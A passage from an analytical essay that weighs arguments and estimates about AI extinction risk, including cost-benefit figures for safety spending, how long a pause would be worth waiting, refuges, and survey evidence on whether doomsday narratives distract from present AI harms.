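Another problem with using Ord's 10% is that it covers *existential* catastrophe, which includes futures where people survive but permanently lose control. The calculation treats every one of those futures as killing five billion people, so the figure could be too high. It could also be too low, because Ord's definition excludes a disaster that kills billions and is followed by recovery. The estimate also dates from 2020, when he gave human-level AI only a 50% chance of arriving within a century.

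Readers who distrust Ord's numbers can use the lowest estimate from the 2022 forecasting tournament, the superforecasters' 0.38% chance that AI causes extinction by 2100, or about 0.05% per decade. At the cautious values above, spending $10 billion would still be worthwhile if it removed about 2% of that risk. The case for cheap precautions therefore depends little on the probability, provided the precautions work at all.

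### Is a 1% chance enough?

The philosopher Richard Chappell thinks the case can do without detailed estimates. Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. People will eventually build superintelligence, and nobody can be confident that it is more than ten years away. Reasonable uncertainty allows at least a 1% chance within five years.
2. The stakes are so high that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive it.
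3. Even if progress is slower and smoother, people could gradually lose power to AI.
4. A 1% chance, within a decade, of a technology we can't be confident of surviving is a credible near-term risk, and nobody should neglect such a risk.

He concludes that AI risk warrants urgent investigation and precaution. He doesn't specify which precautions to take, because he is addressing people who think the subject isn't worth discussing.

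The commenter fergusq gave the most detailed reply, starting from a base rate. Superintelligence could arrive in any of many decades, so the chance for any one of them is far below 1% unless there is strong evidence for it. Fergusq saw little such evidence, because today's language models can't assess what they lack and learn it efficiently. Rapid early progress is also weak evidence. Ada Lovelace was writing about programs for Charles Babbage's planned computer in 1843, but the first general-purpose electronic computer was built a hundred years later.

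Chappell answered that superintelligence is much more likely in a decade that follows startling progress, when a fair number of experts think it may be close, than in a decade picked at random. He thought Lovelace should also have given rapid progress a better chance than usual, while still being 99% sure that it would soon hit an obstacle. Another commenter, David Mathers, calculated that a 25% chance over the next century is 2.5% per decade if spread evenly, and that cutting this fivefold for the coming decade still leaves 0.5%.

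Chappell's argument is stronger. A base rate is useful when nothing distinguishes the present from other times, but AI can now complete tasks that take skilled people many hours, which it could not do in 2020. Even the Forecasting Research Institute's cautious experts implied a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Superintelligence is a higher bar, but putting the chance of it within ten years below 1% would take unusual confidence.

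Chappell's fourth step is less secure, because a dangerous technology could arrive without causing a disaster. If the technology had a 1% chance of arriving and then a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, the risk of extinction would be 0.1%. Using Shulman and Thornley's cautious values, removing a 0.1% risk of extinction over ten years would be worth about $1.2 trillion to Americans, and removing a tenth of it would be worth over $100 billion. One person who disagreed with Chappell put the ten-year risk of extinction at one in ten million. Removing that risk entirely would be worth about $120 million, enough to fund some research but little else.

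Fergusq also argued that AI safety is a poor use of a donor's money even if the risk is 1%, because companies and governments already work on it and nobody can do useful research on a system that doesn't exist. The first reason is about where an additional dollar does the most good. Society could be right to take a risk seriously even if one donor could find something better to fund. The second reason is the same as Ng's objection about Mars and has the same weakness.

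In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues, much like Chappell, that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before we can ignore it. The Space Shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that its rubber seals might fail in the cold. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1-in-100,000 chance of catastrophe per launch, while the engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk nearer 1 in 100.

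Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in ten million flights as a very crude standard for AI. That can't be a rule for when to proceed, since it would forbid almost any new technology for which someone could imagine a terrible outcome. Price is aware of this problem, which philosophers call *Pascal's mugging*, where a tiny probability of a huge loss dominates every decision. He replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That answers the objection for AI, but a risk can be likely enough to take seriously without being likely enough to justify stopping.

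### How long should people wait for safer AI?

People who count only those alive today and people who also count future generations should both want cheap safety research. They disagree about delay, because people could die while waiting for safer AI if AI would otherwise have cured their diseases. Shulman and Thornley warn that very cautious regulation could deprive people of treatments, but they don't include this loss in their calculations.

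A simple calculation shows how much it matters. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. Suppose that AI would prevent a share $s$ of those deaths. If only the number of present lives matters, a year's delay is worthwhile when it reduces the chance of extinction by more than

$$s \times 0.75 \text{ percentage points}$$

Suppose a pause would cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 5%. If powerful AI would end all death ($s=1$, an unrealistically generous assumption), people alive today should accept a pause of up to about seven years. If it would prevent a tenth of deaths, they should accept nearly seventy years. As long as AI didn't greatly lengthen lives, counting years of life instead of lives would justify an even longer pause, because most people who die in a given year are old.

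A longtermist who expects 99 future people for each one now alive would count extinction as a hundred times worse. The same pause would then justify waiting almost 700 years, even if AI would end all death. In practice a longtermist would stop waiting long before that, because AI might help to prevent pandemics and nuclear war. At the rates Shulman and Thornley use, these would have a better than 40% chance of killing at least five billion people during seven centuries.

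The present-day case can support a pause of several years only if the risk is high and the pause would reduce it a lot. If a pause cut the risk from 1% to 0.5%, the longest worthwhile pause would fall to about eight months if AI would end all death, or under seven years if it would prevent a tenth of deaths. Selfish people of different ages would also disagree about whether to pause. A 20-year-old American has roughly a 0.1% chance of dying in the next year and an 80-year-old about 5%, so the older person has much more reason to gamble on AI.

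Longtermism doesn't always favour caution. A commenter on Alexander's post pointed out that someone who judges outcomes only by total future happiness could prefer a 99% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of a glorious future across the galaxy to a guaranteed five billion years on Earth. Most people, including many longtermists, would find that preference monstrous.

### Who would pay for a refuge?

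The other clear case of disagreement is refuges, which are well-supplied shelters where a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild. If only present lives count, going from 80% of people dead to 81% is as bad as going from 99% to 100%, but longtermists consider the last percentage point by far the worst because it also rules out everyone who might have come afterwards.

By Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, a guaranteed place in a refuge for the next decade is worth about $37,000 to the person who gets it (a 1.03% risk of death times $7 million, discounted for ten years). That amount would hardly pay for an underground home with years of food, so a government that considers only people alive today would build few refuges or none.

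Shulman and Thornley propose that governments should also count what citizens will pay for the sake of their moral beliefs, as agencies sometimes do when they value wilderness or access for disabled people. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year to protect humanity's future, the total would be $1.65 billion a year, which Shulman and Thornley think is enough for extensive refuges. Some voters may be willing to contribute. In one study they cite, 23% of people judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. That rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they told people to assume that future life would be much better than life today.

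Shulman and Thornley also claim that a government following ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by nearly as much as a longtermist one, because the best measures come first and each makes the next less useful. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered disease escapes this decade, and a 10% chance that it then destroys civilisation permanently, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories might halve the first chance, reducing the total to 0.5%. Halving the second chance through better detection would then remove only another 0.25 percentage points.

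This is persuasive for pandemics but less so for AI. A refuge would be of little use against an AI system that searched for survivors. The most disputed measure for AI is slowing its development, and Shulman and Thornley list paying researchers to stay away from dangerous technologies among the policies that only a longtermist government would adopt. Their method also counts only deaths as harms, so it would give no weight to a regime that used AI to stay in power for centuries without killing anyone, even though the people living under it would include today's children and their descendants. For such outcomes, the argument needs some concern for later generations, but much less than strong longtermism demands.

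### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Many critics think that concern for people alive today is a reason to focus on the problems AI poses now. In May 2023, soon after Hinton's warnings and an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, wrote that people should recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and attend to today's problems. The next month, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", an editorial in *Nature*, argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulating them.

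Price calls the editorial close to reckless. He argues that *Nature* could not have had the expertise to rule out a danger that leading scientists in the field took seriously, and that it also attacked their motives. His criticism of the dismissal is fair, but it doesn't address the claim that talking about the risk has bad effects.

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp object to treating AGI as inevitable and to multiplying a small, subjective probability by a practically infinite number of future people. This calculation makes any harm to people now living look trivial, and it entirely leaves out principles such as human rights, which are hard to quantify. They also think advocates neglect other routes to disaster, such as human rights violations eroding democracy until societies can no longer cooperate against serious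 threats.

Shulman and Thornley avoid the complaint about infinite future people by leaving those people out, but the complaint about false precision still applies. Their exact-looking figure of $646 billion depends on a 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk, which they chose because it seemed easy to achieve. Their method also can't account for a right that the government may not trade away.

Müller and Spielkamp add that extinction is a convenient worry for AI companies, because their profits are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't. This argument is weaker now that people have proposed laws to address the risk, since a halt to training or a ban on superintelligence would cost the companies a great deal.

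#### What the survey experiments found

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested how such narratives affect public opinion. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with a total of 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American.

Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the style would be the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how big their impact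 would be.

As expected, the doomsday headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The next table shows how the same headlines affected opinions about *immediate* harms. The p-values are adjusted for the large number of tests, and a value below 0.05 is usually considered statistically significant.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
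|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | February, 3,000 people | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June, 4,800 people | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June, 4,800 people | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May, 3,000 people | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June, 4,800 people | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May, 3,000 people | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
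| Impact | June, 4,800 people | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are increases. The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in May, which only just misses statistical significance and is the one real hint of distraction. It didn't reappear in June with a larger sample. The paper's title is a bit too confident, and "we found no consistent sign of distraction" would be closer to the results. Participants in the June experiment also thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

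The experiments can't show whether the same is true of a society over several years, because participants read a few headlines once and could rate every danger as serious without giving anything up. Legislatures and foundations have to choose, since time or money spent on one problem can't be spent on another. Critics are mostly worried about those choices, and a survey of the public is weak evidence about them.

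#### Money and laws

The evidence on funding and law is thinner, and it is mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, five months after the one-sentence statement on extinction, dealt with discrimination, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as extreme risks. The British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later devoted three of its four discussions of risk to extreme dangers and one to democracy, human rights and fairness. Its organisers explained that existing national and international bodies were better placed to handle the immediate problems.

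Müller and Spielkamp note that one foundation, Open Philanthropy, has put $336 million into AI safety research, and that a fellowship it funded placed an adviser with a US senator who later became one of four leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This is good evidence that people worried about extinction have influence, but not that they took it from anyone else, because Open Philanthropy might never have spent that money on algorithmic bias.

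Groups that work on present harms did not obviously suffer at first. In 2021 the Ford Foundation granted the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, when extinction was in the news, it gave the group another $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. But interest in AI had grown rapidly after ChatGPT, and the group might have received even more if nobody had mentioned extinction. Settling the matter would require knowing how funders and legislators would have behaved in that case, which is very hard to find out.

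### Agreeing on policies without agreeing on reasons

The two sides could cooperate without settling any of this. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) borrow from constitutional law the idea of an *incompletely theorized agreement*, in which people agree on what to do, setting aside their reasons. Such agreements suit urgent problems when the underlying disagreement looks impossible to resolve in time. The drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights reached one in 1948 despite having very different ideas about where rights come from.

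Stix and Maas think a field that quarrels in public loses influence, because politicians start to treat it as a set of rival interest groups. They cite nanotechnology as a warning, since a bitter public debate in 2003 reduced a complicated subject to two irreconcilable camps. They contrast this with the scientists who opposed missile defences during the Cold War, who agreed on concrete goals, built contacts in both Washington and Moscow, and helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting such defences.

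Independent audits of AI systems are an obvious candidate for this kind of agreement, since an auditor can use the same access to check whether a system shows racial bias and whether it gives users help with weapons. Rules that make companies report serious incidents are another obvious candidate.

Müller and Spielkamp doubt that real dialogue is possible while one side's method always ranks extinction above everything else. Shulman and Thornley's proposal would remove much of that obstacle. They want longtermists to commit, in politics, to policies that pass a cost-benefit test based on what citizens are willing to pay, and not to press privately for more. AlgorithmWatch would still object that such a test can't account for rights. But both sides could support an audit without accepting each other's theory, whereas a long halt to AI development would force them to argue about how large the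 risk is and whose lives count.
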